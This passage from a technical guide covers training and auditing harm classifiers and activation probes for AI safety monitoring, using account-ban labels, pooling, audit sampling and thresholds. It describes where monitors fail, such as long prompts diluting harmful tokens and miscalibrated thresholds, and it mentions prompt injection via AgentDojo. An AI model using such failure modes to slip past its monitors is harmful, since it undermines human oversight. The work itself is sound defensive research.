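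Only one training turn in 400 is harmful, so the turn that scores 0.60 has a true probability of 0.20 of being harmful. It also scores only slightly higher than harmless turns, so a harmless topic can easily match it. The topic only needs to be 1.5 times as common among the harmless turns of banned accounts as among those of unbanned ones, compared with 12 times in the running example. Testing on inherited labels hardly helps, because even a perfect ranking would have a measured AUC of 0.5025. A team would need over 100,000 turns of each label to distinguish that from guessing, even if the turns were independent.

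The easiest improvement is to find out which conversations led to the ban. If the ban record lists the two conversations with the harmful turns, the team can discard the other 38, which brings the witness rate back to 0.1. If the record has only a date, the team can keep the last five conversations before it. If both harmful turns are among the 50 turns in those conversations, the witness rate is 0.04 and the score rises from 0.60 to 0.83. The team should then also take five conversations from each unbanned account, so that the amount of history doesn't predict the label.

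### Pooling turns, then conversations

When nothing narrows the search, a team can pool twice. It combines turn scores into conversation scores, combines those into an account score, and compares only the account score with the label. Under the standard MIL assumption at both levels, an account is harmful if any turn in any conversation is:

$$y_{\text{account}} = \max_c \, \max_t \, y_{c,t},$$

where $y_{c,t}$ is the label of turn $t$ in conversation $c$.

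Turn scores and conversation scores can also be combined by different rules. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy as one reason for a ban. A suitable method for labels based on a rule like that is to score each conversation by its highest turn score, then score the account by the mean of its two or three highest conversation scores.

In the next table, the two harmful turns are in different conversations and score 0.9, and all other turns score 0.05. The last column gives the score of an account whose 400 turns all score 0.05.

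| Pooling function | All 400 turns at once | Turns, then conversations | Account with no harmful turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Noisy-OR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear softmax | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The mean and noisy-OR give the two accounts nearly the same score. Linear softmax does better when applied in two steps, because the first step pools each harmful turn with only nine others. The maximum separates the accounts best, but each training update uses only one turn in 400.

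Network security has a similar problem, since a company may know that a computer is infected without knowing which of its connections the malware made. According to *Discriminative models for multi-instance problems with tree-structure* (2017), even experienced analysts find it almost impossible to label individual connections. *Nested Multiple Instance Learning in Modelling of HTTP network traffic* (Pevný and Dědič, 2020) gives the example of a request to google.com from an infected computer. The user may have searched for something, or the malware may have checked for an internet connection.

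Their network pools the parts of each web address, then the requests to each server, then the servers that the computer contacted, using both the mean and the maximum at each level. The maximum helps detect malware that contacts one unusual server, while the mean helps detect malware such as adware, which contacts only legitimate servers but changes how often the computer contacts each kind. An AI account can show the second pattern too. For example, someone running a fake-review business might ask for a thousand ordinary product reviews, and the ban would be right even though no single turn is harmful. The team should leave such an account out of turn-level training, as it should conversations in which no single turn is harmful.

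Pevný and Dědič trained models on October 2017 traffic from more than 500 corporate customers of Cisco and tested them on traffic from 3 November. One model learned from labels on five-minute windows of a computer's traffic, and another from labels on single requests. In classifying whole computers, over 95% of the flags from both models were correct, compared with under 50% for two earlier methods. The model trained on window labels did slightly better than the one trained on request labels.

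This is encouraging for coarse labels, but the paper didn't test the window-trained model on single requests, so it doesn't establish that the model can find the malicious ones. The labels were also cleaner than most bans because they came from a curated blacklist of web addresses, so nearly every infected window contained an identifiable malicious request.

The blacklist missed some malware, and the researchers simulated this with what they call the Grill test. They divided the malicious servers in the test data into five groups, relabelled each group in turn as harmless in training, and checked whether the model still found it. Another version removed the group from the training data, as if the malware were new. Here the window-trained model was less robust than the request-trained one. The researchers couldn't explain this but suggested that the window-trained model had too few training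 samples. A safety team can run the same test by marking every account banned for one kind of abuse as unbanned in the training data, then checking whether the trained classifier still finds that abuse.

Pevný and Dědič also trace a verdict back to its cause. They remove all requests to one server at a time, see which removal lowers the computer's score most, and repeat. For an account, the team would remove whole conversations. This works with any pooling function whose output changes when a conversation is removed, but the maximum may not change. In the example above, removing either harmful conversation leaves the account's score at 0.90 because the other also scores 0.90.

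### Errors that come with a ban

Some bans are for reasons outside the text. Anthropic lists unsupported locations and violations of its terms of service as reasons for a ban, and a company may also ban an account that paid with a stolen card. If half of all bans are unrelated to the text, the witness rate falls from 0.5% to 0.25%.

Location bans do more damage than that, because they lead the classifier to treat a turn's language as evidence of harm. Suppose 3% of the turns in banned accounts are in a language that accounts for 1% of the turns in unbanned ones. A harmless greeting in that language then scores about 0.75, well above the 0.60 of the harmful turn. This error is the easiest to filter out. The team keeps only accounts banned for a recorded reason that concerns content or, if no reason was recorded, accounts in which a reviewer marked at least one conversation.

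When an account is stolen, its label fits only the messages the thief wrote. Login records can show when the account changed hands. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how usual each browser attribute is for a user, roughly as the share of the user's past events that had it. Someone who has always used Chrome gets a low value on their first day with Firefox. A new browser alone is weak evidence of theft, but if the browser, device and country all change on the same day, the team training the classifier can discard the account's earlier messages.

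Accounts that several people share from the start have no such date. The other users' harmless turns lower the witness rate. The team can remove some of these turns by grouping conversations by device, but this doesn't separate people who share a device.

Some unbanned accounts contain abuse that nobody noticed. If they average one harmful turn per 400, the score of the harmful turn falls from 0.60 to 0.55. A ban rule that requires repeated violations guarantees some of these errors, because it leaves accounts with a single violation unbanned. The team can exclude accounts that have received a warning, but this misses the unnoticed abuse. Running a sensitive detector over the unbanned accounts and dropping every account it flags would remove some of that abuse, but also harmless conversations on sensitive topics, which the classifier needs in its training data. Having people read the flagged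 accounts is slower but keeps those conversations.

The hardest errors to remove come from the detector that the new classifier is supposed to replace. If the company bans only accounts that this detector flags, the labels reflect what the detector catches. A kind of abuse that it always misses will be about as common in banned accounts as in unbanned ones, so the new classifier will score it at about 0.50, the same as a greeting. If the classifier is then retrained on bans based on its own scores, it can keep missing this abuse.

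Labels from another source can fix this, but filtering can't. Anthropic says its enforcement under the EU's Digital Services Act combines proactive detection and user reports. If the ban record includes which of these started the case, the team can check whether the classifier also finds abuse that only users reported.

Drew and colleagues' study of the security company CrowdStrike, published in September 2026, shows how much the source can matter. Attackers sometimes get into a customer's account on CrowdStrike's platform and use it to switch off security alerts. The researchers took labels from four sources:

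- confirmed hits from the company's existing detection rules
- tickets from threat hunters, which identified malicious users
- exercises in which CrowdStrike's own staff imitated attackers
- investigations that began without an automated alert

These produced only 28 known cases over three months. The existing high-priority rules had caught one of them, so a team that took labels only from those alerts would have had one positive example.

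With so few cases, the researchers preferred methods that don't learn from labels. An anomaly detector picks out unusual events, and a formula combines its score with warning signs that investigators ranked by seriousness. The researchers used the labels only to tune the weights in the formula and to test the result. The new system caught 39% of the 28 cases, but that figure is probably too high because they tuned and tested the system on the same cases.

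A five-month trial on live data is better evidence. Investigators confirmed 23 of the 173 alerts they reviewed from the new system, or 13.3%, compared with 3.7% of 1,925 alerts from the old rules. The high-priority rules had missed 19 of those 23. But about seven in eight of the new alerts were false, so most bans or training labels based on such alerts without review would be wrong.

The staff exercises have an extra advantage for turn classifiers, because employees who imitate attackers can record which of their own messages were harmful. However, a few employees won't write like the full range of real attackers, so the classifier may learn the employees' style.

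### What ban and appeal figures say about label errors

A company that wants to know how many of its bans were mistakes may look at appeals first. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans for the second half of 2024. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million bans, and the campaign site No AI Lockout, citing Anthropic, reports 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans.

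Anthropic therefore overturned 4.2% of appealed bans in the first period and 3.3% in the second, or 0.14% and 0.12% of all bans. The percentages of appealed bans would estimate the error rate if appealed bans were a random sample of all bans and every appeal reached the right result. The percentages of all bans would do so if everyone wrongly banned appealed and won. Neither condition is realistic, and the two estimates differ by a factor of about 30.

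A banned user has to log in and fill in a form to appeal. Someone with a spare account may not bother, whether or not the ban was fair, while someone who depends on the account has a strong reason to try. Reviewers can also uphold a mistaken ban. More importantly for training, appeals don't reveal harmful accounts that the company never banned, or which turns in a banned account are harmful. For example, reviewers may correctly uphold a ban for using the service from an unsupported location, but using that ban to label the account's turns as harmful would mislabel every one of them.

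The totals also change too fast for old error rates to be much use. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The 2025 page mentions only usage policy violations as grounds for enforcement, while both 2026 editions add the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. The new wording may describe existing practice, but it is a reason not to read the increase as a sixteenfold rise in harmful text.

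For a team in this position, a random sample of all bans since July 2024 would draw 78% of its accounts from the last six months of the period. If a wave of automated sign-ups caused the increase in bans, the classifier would mostly learn to recognize those accounts. Sampling separately by ban reason and by month prevents this. To measure label error, the team can draw 200 content bans at random and have people read the accounts' conversations. If they find that 20 of the 200 accounts have no harmful turn, the error rate is roughly between 7% and 15%.

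### Account labels in email and bot detection

Yahoo Mail has used a single-message classifier trained on sender labels. Grbovic, Halawi and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Folders Do You Really Need?*, sorted email into categories such as shopping, travel and personal messages. They took five random messages from each of about 210,000 labelled senders, gave each message its sender's label and trained a classifier on the text, without any information about the sender.

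Leaving out the sender stops the classifier from memorising who sends what. A safety team should likewise leave out the account's age, country and payment plan if it wants a score for the text. Taking five messages per sender also stops the busiest senders from dominating. This works less well for accounts, though, because five random turns from the 400-turn account would include a harmful one only 2.5% of the time.

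Yahoo's labels were far better suited to copying. Grbovic and colleagues give the example of a mixed sender, such as a recruiter or travel agent, whose messages are automated 90% of the time and personal otherwise, a witness rate of 0.9. Yahoo used the message classifier only for the roughly 8% of traffic where it had no confident label for the sender. This traffic includes messages from mixed senders, for whom copied labels are least reliable. The paper doesn't report a separate accuracy for the message classifier, so the classifier's use in a working system is weak evidence that it classified single messages correctly.

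The comparison of label sources is more directly useful. Labels based on the folders where users put a sender's messages agreed with labels from editors and hand-written rules about 5,000 times and conflicted about 700 times (12%). A safety team that has both automated flags and user reports can make the same comparison with almost no effort.

Bot detection has even fewer reliable labels. Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish warn in *FISSION* (September 2026) that labels based on how researchers collected the accounts may reflect the collection method. In their Twitter data set, the median human account has 864 recorded events and the median bot has 23, so a classifier could do well by counting events.

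Their method first learns from unlabelled accounts. It splits each account's history into up to ten consecutive periods and trains a network to give periods from the same account similar representations. A simple classifier then learns from the labelled accounts. On Wikipedia accounts with at least ten edits, the classifier recognised sockpuppets, which are extra accounts that someone runs under false identities, with 94.6% accuracy using 1% of the training labels. That was 6.1 percentage points higher than the same classifier without the first stage and 0.7 points lower than with all the labels.

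This could help a team that has few trustworthy bans and wants to classify accounts. It is less promising for classifying turns, because the network learns what stays the same throughout an account's history, and two harmful turns in 400 are an exception to that pattern. The Wikipedia results also depended mainly on which pages people edited and when. Removing those features lowered accuracy by 10.4 percentage points, while removing the text of edit comments lowered it by only 0.5. An account label can therefore be easy to predict from information that doesn't help classify any particular message.

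Yang and colleagues kept each account's activity entirely in either the training data or the test data. A turn classifier needs the same precaution, since it could otherwise appear to detect harm when it is only recognising a banned user's writing style.

### Rare and changing harms

Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, argue that easily collected account labels won't work for child sexual abuse. They draw a comparison with a Facebook system for finding spam, scam, fake and compromised accounts. That system trains a neural network on many approximate labels from rules, heuristics and user reports, then uses the network's output to train smaller models on accounts that people have labelled. It reduced the share of abusive accounts on Facebook from 5.2% to 3.8%. At a threshold where 95% of its flags were right, it caught half of the abusive accounts.

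Levy and Robinson give several reasons why this wouldn't carry over to grooming. Spammers need to reach thousands of people and so leave a visible pattern, while a groomer contacts a few children and tries to seem normal to them. Victims often don't report the abuse because they are afraid or ashamed, or don't yet recognise it. Offenders also change their methods when a platform adds a feature or when police arrest one of them, and rules based on the old methods then produce wrong labels.

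Rarity alone could make most of a detector's flags wrong. If a detector had the same error rates as Facebook's but its target accounts were 100 times as rare, only about 15% of its flags would be right. If they were 1,000 times as rare, about 2% would be right.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to an AI company that can read its users' conversations. Levy and Robinson were writing about encrypted platforms, where a classifier can use only information such as who contacts whom, and reviewers can't check its flags against the messages. They also argue their case without testing it in an experiment. But rarity and changing tactics are just as much of a problem when the text is available, because a new tactic first appears in accounts that nobody has banned, where every turn inherits a harmless label.

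For common kinds of abuse, it may still be worth training in the same order as Facebook, with a network trained on account labels first and the final turn classifier then fitted on turns that people have labelled. For rare and serious harms, the few confirmed accounts are more useful as material for reviewers to read and label. If 2 of an account's 400 turns are harmful, the account's label is a poor training signal, but a reviewer can find both turns in an afternoon, which also leaves 398 turns labelled harmless from the same user.

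## Checking accuracy on individual turns

Turns that people have labelled are useful for training, and they are also the only direct way to check whether a trained classifier identifies the right turns.

### Two classifiers with identical conversation scores

Suppose two classifiers score the conversations in the running example. In each harmful conversation, classifier A gives 0.95 to the harmful turn and 0.05 to the other nine turns. Classifier B gives 0.95 to a harmless turn next to the harmful one and 0.05 to the rest. Both give 0.05 to every turn in the harmless conversations.

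The two sets of scores differ only in their order, so the maximum, the mean and noisy-OR all give A and B the same conversation scores. Any accuracy figure based on those scores will also be the same, no matter how many conversations are labeled. On individual turns, A makes no mistakes, while B misses all 1,000 harmful turns and flags 1,000 harmless ones.

Conversation accuracy also weighs missed harmful turns and false alarms very differently. If a conversation has three harmful turns and a classifier catches each with probability 0.5, independently, it still flags the conversation 87.5% of the time. But a single false alarm is enough to flag a harmless conversation. In the extreme case that Carbonneau and colleagues describe, a classifier gets only 1% of the instances in each negative bag wrong and therefore misclassifies every negative bag. A false alarm in a harmful conversation doesn't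 lower conversation accuracy, and it can hide a miss, as it does for classifier B.

Conversation length also distorts conversation-level accuracy, which counts a conversation of 40 turns the same as one of four. Cheplygina and colleagues note that misclassifying a large bag (here, a long conversation) affects accuracy on instances (turns) more than misclassifying a small one. A classifier that fails mainly on long conversations can therefore have high accuracy on conversations and still misclassify most turns.

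Training on bag accuracy can produce these errors. In one experiment by Carbonneau and colleagues, the positive instances were images of three different letters. A method that recognised one letter could classify the bag correctly while ignoring the other two. Methods that optimised bag accuracy did worse on instances than their results on bags suggested, even when positive bags contained many positive instances. For the same reason, maximum pooling can miss a harmful answer that follows a harmful request.

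### Studies that measured both levels

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest comparison. The Sing Team at Ant Group trained four activation probes with the same data, base model and architecture, varying only the training method. The table gives the average AUC over three test sets, first for telling unsafe responses from safe ones and then for doing the same with tokens.

| Training method | Whole responses | Tokens |
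|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every token | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Kelp | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 |

A team that chose a method by its results on whole responses would pick Kelp. On individual tokens, Kelp was the worst of the four methods on the Sing Team's two new test sets, but not on FineHarm, where all four token AUCs were within 0.01 of one another. The differences on whole responses are also small, and the Sing Team reproduced the competing methods itself.

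Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, found a much larger gap. Their monitor, ToRA, adds small trainable parts to the upper layers of the model that writes the response. When they trained it on labels for only the last token, it caught 19.9% of unsafe responses during generation, at a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of safe ones. Adding labels at 128 positions within each response raised this to 83.5%. The F1 on complete responses was about 81.5 either way, so testing only on complete responses would have missed the difference.

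Both studies look for harm within a single response. The closest result for conversations comes from Shen and colleagues. Their model trained on conversation labels missed 8.9% of harmful conversations but blocked the labelled turn in only 28.2%.

### Drawing and labelling the audit set

An audit needs single turns from across the range of scores, to measure how often the classifier is wrong, and complete conversations, to check whether it picks the right turn. Both should come from accounts that contributed no training data.

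Annotators shouldn't see the conversation's label, as in the first reading of fifty conversations, or the classifier's score. They should see the same earlier turns as the classifier and no later ones. If the classifier reads each turn alone but the team wants to detect harm in context, labelling each turn with and without its history shows how many harmful turns can't be recognised without the earlier turns.

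The audit set's labels should also come from a different source than the training labels. On SingStreamBench, the Sing Team's test set, SingProbe had a response AUC of 98.6% and ToRA 92.8%. Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that the same language model annotated this test set and SingProbe's training data. On a test set from Qwen3Guard's developers, ToRA caught 83.6% of unsafe responses and SingProbe 71.8%, but ToRA had learned where harm begins from a Qwen3Guard model. Each monitor outperformed the other on the test that was closer to its own training labels, which is a good reason to have people label the audit set.

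Two annotators should label some of the same turns. Suppose each marks 14 of 200 turns as harmful, but they agree on only 8 of these. They agree on 94% of all turns, which sounds good until one considers that marking 14 turns each at random would produce about 87% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} \approx 0.54.$$

A classifier that copied one annotator exactly would catch only 57% of the turns the other annotator marked as harmful. With agreement this low, the team should clarify the definition of harm before measuring any classifier.

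### Reweighting and sample size

Drawing equally from each score band finds more harmful turns, but it makes them look far more common than they are. To correct this, the team weights each labelled turn by the number of turns it represents. If band $g$ has $N_g$ turns in live traffic, and annotators find $h_g$ harmful turns among the $n_g$ that they label, the estimated number of harmful turns is

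$$\hat H = \sum_g N_g\,\frac{h_g}{n_g}.$$

Here is an invented example with a million turns:

| Score | Turns in traffic | Turns labelled | Harmful turns found | Estimated harmful turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 2,000 | 300 | 150 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 18,000 | 300 | 15 | 900 |
| Below 0.5 | 980,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.9 seems to catch 150 of 165 harmful turns (91%) without weights, but with weights it catches 1,000 of 1,900 (53%).

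Even 53% may be far too high, because finding no harmful turns among 300 doesn't mean that there are none. If a share $r$ of the band is harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless turns is $(1-r)^{300}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

If the harm rate in the lowest band were at its upper limit of 1%, the band would contain about 9,700 harmful turns. With the other estimates unchanged, the classifier could then be catching as few as 9% of harmful turns. When $n$ labelled turns contain no harm, the upper limit is about $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labelled turns with no harm among them.

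Sampling separately by conversation label reduces the number of turns that need review. Suppose 10,000 of the low-scoring turns come from conversations labelled harmful. If the team checks a random sample of 300 and finds no harm, that group probably contains at most about 100 harmful turns. The team still needs to sample the other 970,000, which come from conversations labelled harmless, because otherwise it would be assuming that those labels are correct.

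The arithmetic also holds only if the turns are independent. Reading all ten turns of 30 conversations gives 300 labels, but if harm tends to fill whole conversations, the sample provides little more information than 30 independent turns, and the upper limit is nearly 10%. Taking one turn from each of 300 conversations avoids this problem.

Annotator mistakes matter most in the lowest band. Each labelled turn there represents 3,267 others, so a single harmless turn marked as harmful would more than double the estimated total. A second person should check every harmful label in that band.

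### What each measure can miss

**Ranking accuracy on turns** is the AUC calculated for turns instead of conversations. It can be high for a classifier that can't locate the harm at all. Suppose a classifier gives all ten turns of every harmful conversation the same high score, and all turns of harmless conversations the same low score. In the running example, its AUC on turns is

$$\frac{10{,}000 + 0.5 \times 9{,}000}{19{,}000} \approx 0.76.$$

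If only 1% of conversations are harmful, as might be true of live traffic, the AUC rises above 0.995, because nearly all harmless turns are then in harmless conversations. Comparing each harmful turn only with harmless turns from the same conversation solves this problem, and lowers this classifier's AUC to 0.5.

**Recall at a fixed false positive rate** is the share of harmful turns that the classifier flags when its threshold is set to flag a fixed share of harmless turns, such as 1%. It is closer to how a monitor works, but the false positive rate can differ on harmless turns that weren't used to set the threshold. In ToRA, a threshold set to flag 5% of safe validation responses flagged 8.3% of held-out safe responses from one of its data sources. Recall is also uncertain when there are few harmful turns. If the classifier catches 40 of 50, the true recall could plausibly be between 66%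 and 90%.

Recall is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. *SpeakerSleuth* (2026), from audio research, tests whether models can find the turns in a dialogue that come from the wrong speaker. When the models compared each turn separately with a reference clip, most found over 95% of the wrong-speaker turns, but only about 20% of the turns they flagged were from the wrong speaker.

**The hit rate** is the share of harmful conversations in which the highest-scoring turn is harmful. It suits a reviewer who starts reading at that turn. Random guessing gives 10% if one turn in ten is harmful and 50% if half are, so the hit rate needs to be compared with that baseline. It also ignores other harmful turns and all false alarms in harmless conversations. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on finding the faulty turn in failed conversations, also reports average precision. This is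 the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the faulty turns. If the faulty turns rank first and fourth, average precision is $(1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$.

**Delay** is the number of turns from the first harmful turn to the first alert. An alert three turns early and another three turns late average to zero, so early and late alerts need separate figures. Misses also need their own figure, because a conversation with no alert has no delay to average. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 had the smallest average distance between the alert and the labelled turn, at 0.33 turns, compared with 1.02 for TurnGate. But Llama Guard 3 missed 99.8% of harmful conversations, and the published rates suggest that its average comes from about three conversations.

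The next table shows that the choice of measure can change which monitor looks best. Zibakhsh and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 1% of safe validation responses, then tested the monitors on 813 unsafe responses.

| Monitor | Unsafe responses flagged | First flag within the unsafe passage | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 61.0% | 43.3% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 48.5% | 37.0% | 12 tokens |
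| ToRA | 59.5% | 50.2% | 8 tokens |

Qwen3Guard flags the most responses, but 29% of its first flags are outside the unsafe passage, compared with 16% for ToRA. Qwen3Guard's delay is partly due to a rule that requires two unsafe tokens in a row. In a single pilot run, ToRA was trained without labels for where the harm began. It caught 85.0% of unsafe responses at the 5% threshold, but its median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5.

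Some measures of detection speed don't account for where the harm begins. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that its monitor detects 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences. If the harm in a response starts in the fifth sentence, a detection that early is premature, but it still counts toward the 90.5%.

Fang and colleagues compared where monitors intervened with human labels on 300 responses in which people had marked the first unsafe token. Two monitors trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor, tended to intervene before the harm appeared. Fang and colleagues' own monitor followed the human labels more closely. However, they compared the overall distributions of positions, which can match even when individual alarms are wrong. For example, if harm begins 20% of the way through one response and 80% of the way through another, a monitor that swaps the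 two positions matches the distribution exactly but misplaces both alarms. They also chose responses in which the unsafe passage was easy to find.

### Cheap diagnostic tests

Four tests can reveal a badly trained classifier before a full audit. The expected results below are for a classifier meant to detect harm in each individual turn. A classifier meant to detect harm anywhere in the prefix should keep its score high after the harmful turn.

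| Test | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Score the harmless turns of harmful-labelled conversations | The same range as turns from harmless-labelled conversations | Higher scores |
| Remove the top-scored turn and rescore | The conversation scores like a harmless one, and the remaining text is harmless | The score hardly changes, or the harmful turn is still there |
| Shuffle the turns | The high score moves with the harmful turn | The high score stays in the same position |
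| Move a harmless turn into another conversation | The turn still scores low, and the other turns' scores barely change | The turn's score rises, or it raises the scores around it |

In the test on harmless turns, it helps to separate the turns before the harmful one from those after it. High scores on the earlier turns suggest that the classifier has learned an opening, topic or style that harmful conversations share. If only the later turns score high, the classifier is probably still responding to the harmful turn.

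The removal test works best on conversations in which annotators found exactly one harmful turn, since any other harmful turns should keep the score high. Someone also has to read the remaining turns to check for harm, because the score can fall even when the classifier has flagged the wrong turn. For example, if a classifier has learned to flag a role-play opening, removing that opening lowers the score. With maximum pooling and separately scored turns, the new conversation score is the old second-highest turn score, so the reading is the main part of the test.

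Shuffling the turns should not change the scores of a classifier that scores each turn separately. If it does, the input contains information about position. For a classifier that also reads earlier turns, whether a score should change depends on the harm. A request for a threatening letter should score high anywhere in the conversation, but the question about which running club trains on Tuesdays should score low if shuffling puts it before the user's plan to confront his former colleague. Shuffling whole exchanges is better than shuffling single messages, because an answer without its question is unlike anything in the training data. Small changes in score may only reflect how odd the shuffled conversation is.

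Moving a turn into a different conversation can show whether a false alarm comes from the turn itself or from the conversation around it. If a role-play opening scores high even in a conversation about gardening, the classifier is reacting to the opening. The surrounding conversation is the cause if an ordinary thank-you scores low in the gardening conversation but high after a harmful answer.

A team can also plant a harmful turn in a harmless conversation to create a test with a known answer. The planted turn should score high and the turns around it low. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* uses planted mistakes for a similar reason. In the paper's freely generated conversations, a language model had to label the faulty turns, so the labels depended on the model's accuracy and how it interpreted ambiguous questions. A planted turn could score high because of the sudden change of subject rather than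 the harm, so the team should plant a harmless turn on an equally unrelated subject in the same place and check that it scores low.

SingStreamBench has ready-made tests of this kind for single responses. The Sing Team built it because most unsafe responses in existing data sets become harmful near the start, so a monitor can do well just by reacting to the user's question. Some of its examples pair a harmful question with a safe refusal, and others take the harmless beginning of a response and continue it harmlessly. A monitor should flag neither. In a third group, background information or a disclaimer comes before the harmful text, and the monitor should flag the response only once the harmful text begins. People checked the 210 examples in the main set, and a larger version has 2,428.

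## Setting thresholds and tracing monitoring errors

A classifier can do well on an audit of single turns and still flag far too many conversations, because every turn is another chance for a false alarm. If it flags a share $p$ of harmless turns and its errors are independent, the share of harmless $n$-turn conversations with at least one flag is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The last column below applies the same formula to an account with 100 harmless conversations of 20 turns each.

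| False positive rate on turns | 20-turn conversations flagged | 50-turn conversations flagged | Accounts flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 9.5% |

To flag no more than 0.1% of harmless 20-turn conversations, the classifier can therefore afford only one false alarm in 20,000 turns.

Harmful conversations are so rare that wrong flags far outnumber correct ones even if the monitor flags only 2% of harmless conversations. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of those. In a million conversations, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 20,000, so fewer than 1 flag in 200 is correct. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, about 1 flag in 12 is correct.

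Real errors are rarely independent. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each item has an error rate of $p$, the rate for a group of $n$ items lies between $p$ and $np$ under any dependence. For 20 turns and a turn rate of 0.1%, that is between 0.1% and 2%, and independent errors would give a rate close to the top of that range. Suppose only 0.2% of harmless conversations cause false alarms, all of them about toxic chemicals, and the classifier flags half the turns in each. The turn rate is still 0.1%, but the conversation rate is 0.2% instead of the nearly 2% expected under independence.

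The drawback is that the same people get flagged repeatedly. In this example, nearly all of a chemistry teacher's conversations about toxic chemicals would be flagged, and an overall rate of 0.2% would not show this. Teams should therefore also calculate the rate for each subject and language.

### Setting the threshold on whole conversations

Measuring the conversation rate directly is safer because the turn rate doesn't determine it. The team collects harmless conversations from live traffic, at most one per account, and keeps only the highest turn score from each. It then sorts these scores and picks a threshold that only an acceptably small share of them exceed.

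The number of conversations this takes comes from the same calculation as the upper limit in an audit. Gao gives a minimum of 59 independent harmless cases for a false positive rate of at most 5%, at 95% confidence. For a rate of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995, and the threshold must be the highest score among them. With 10,000 conversations, the threshold can be the fifth-highest score, which is usually lower and catches more harm. Someone should read the top-scoring conversations first, because a sample of 10,000 will contain one harmful conversation on average, and leaving it in could push the threshold too high.

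Gao tested monitors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. One benchmark had only 23 harmless cases for setting thresholds, too few even for a 10% false positive rate. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor flagged nothing. Anyone who saw only the resulting false positive rate of zero might have thought the monitor was excellent.

In another benchmark, AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. An activation probe had an AUC of 0.92 on single attempts at a task. A second test was harder because each case covered ten attempts at the same task. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which an attack succeeded.

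Thresholds can also become unreliable on new data. Two of the AgentDojo monitors had thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases, but they flagged 18.7% and 20.0% in the test. There were enough cases to set these thresholds, so Gao attributes the gap to a difference between the calibration and test data. A team should measure the false positive rate again whenever it changes the assistant or opens the service to a new group of users.

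### Probes that have to read a million tokens

False alarms also add up within a single message if a probe scores every token and the highest score is used for the whole message. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. At Google DeepMind, they trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The attacks in the training data had fewer than 10,000 tokens each, but users can submit whole code repositories, so the researchers also tested prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

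Probes trained on short prompts can fail on long ones because of how they pool token scores. The researchers first pass the activations at each token $j$ through a small neural network, which gives $y_j$. An attention probe then computes

$$\sum_h \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h\cdot y_j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h\cdot y_j}},$$

where $h$ numbers the probe's attention heads. Each head has a learned vector $v_h$ that produces token scores and another, $q_h$, that determines their weights. Because the weights add up to 1, a long prompt can dilute a harmful passage here too, as it does with a plain mean.

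Suppose a probe with one head scores a prompt that contains 50 harmful tokens. Each harmful token has a score of 3, each harmless token has a score of −3, and each harmful token gets about 55 times as much weight as a harmless one ($e^4$ against $e^0$). In a 1,000-token prompt, the harmful tokens get 74% of the weight and the pooled score is 1.5. In a 900,000-token prompt, they get 0.3% of the weight and the pooled score is −2.98, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

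Kramár and colleagues tried two alternatives. MultiMax takes the highest token score for each head and adds them up:

$$\sum_h \max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j).$$

Windowed attention computes the weighted average within each run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. For one head, this is

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}}.$$

In the example, both give a score of 3 at either length, because harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the harmful passage.

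The table gives error rates in percent. The cybersecurity prompts in the harmless group, such as questions about past security breaches, are legitimate but resemble attacks. The researchers trained every probe except the one in the third results column on short prompts.

| Test data | Mean | Attention | Attention, long training | MultiMax | Windowed attention | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
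| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Cybersecurity, short | 11.4 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Cybersecurity, multi-turn | 8.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | | | |
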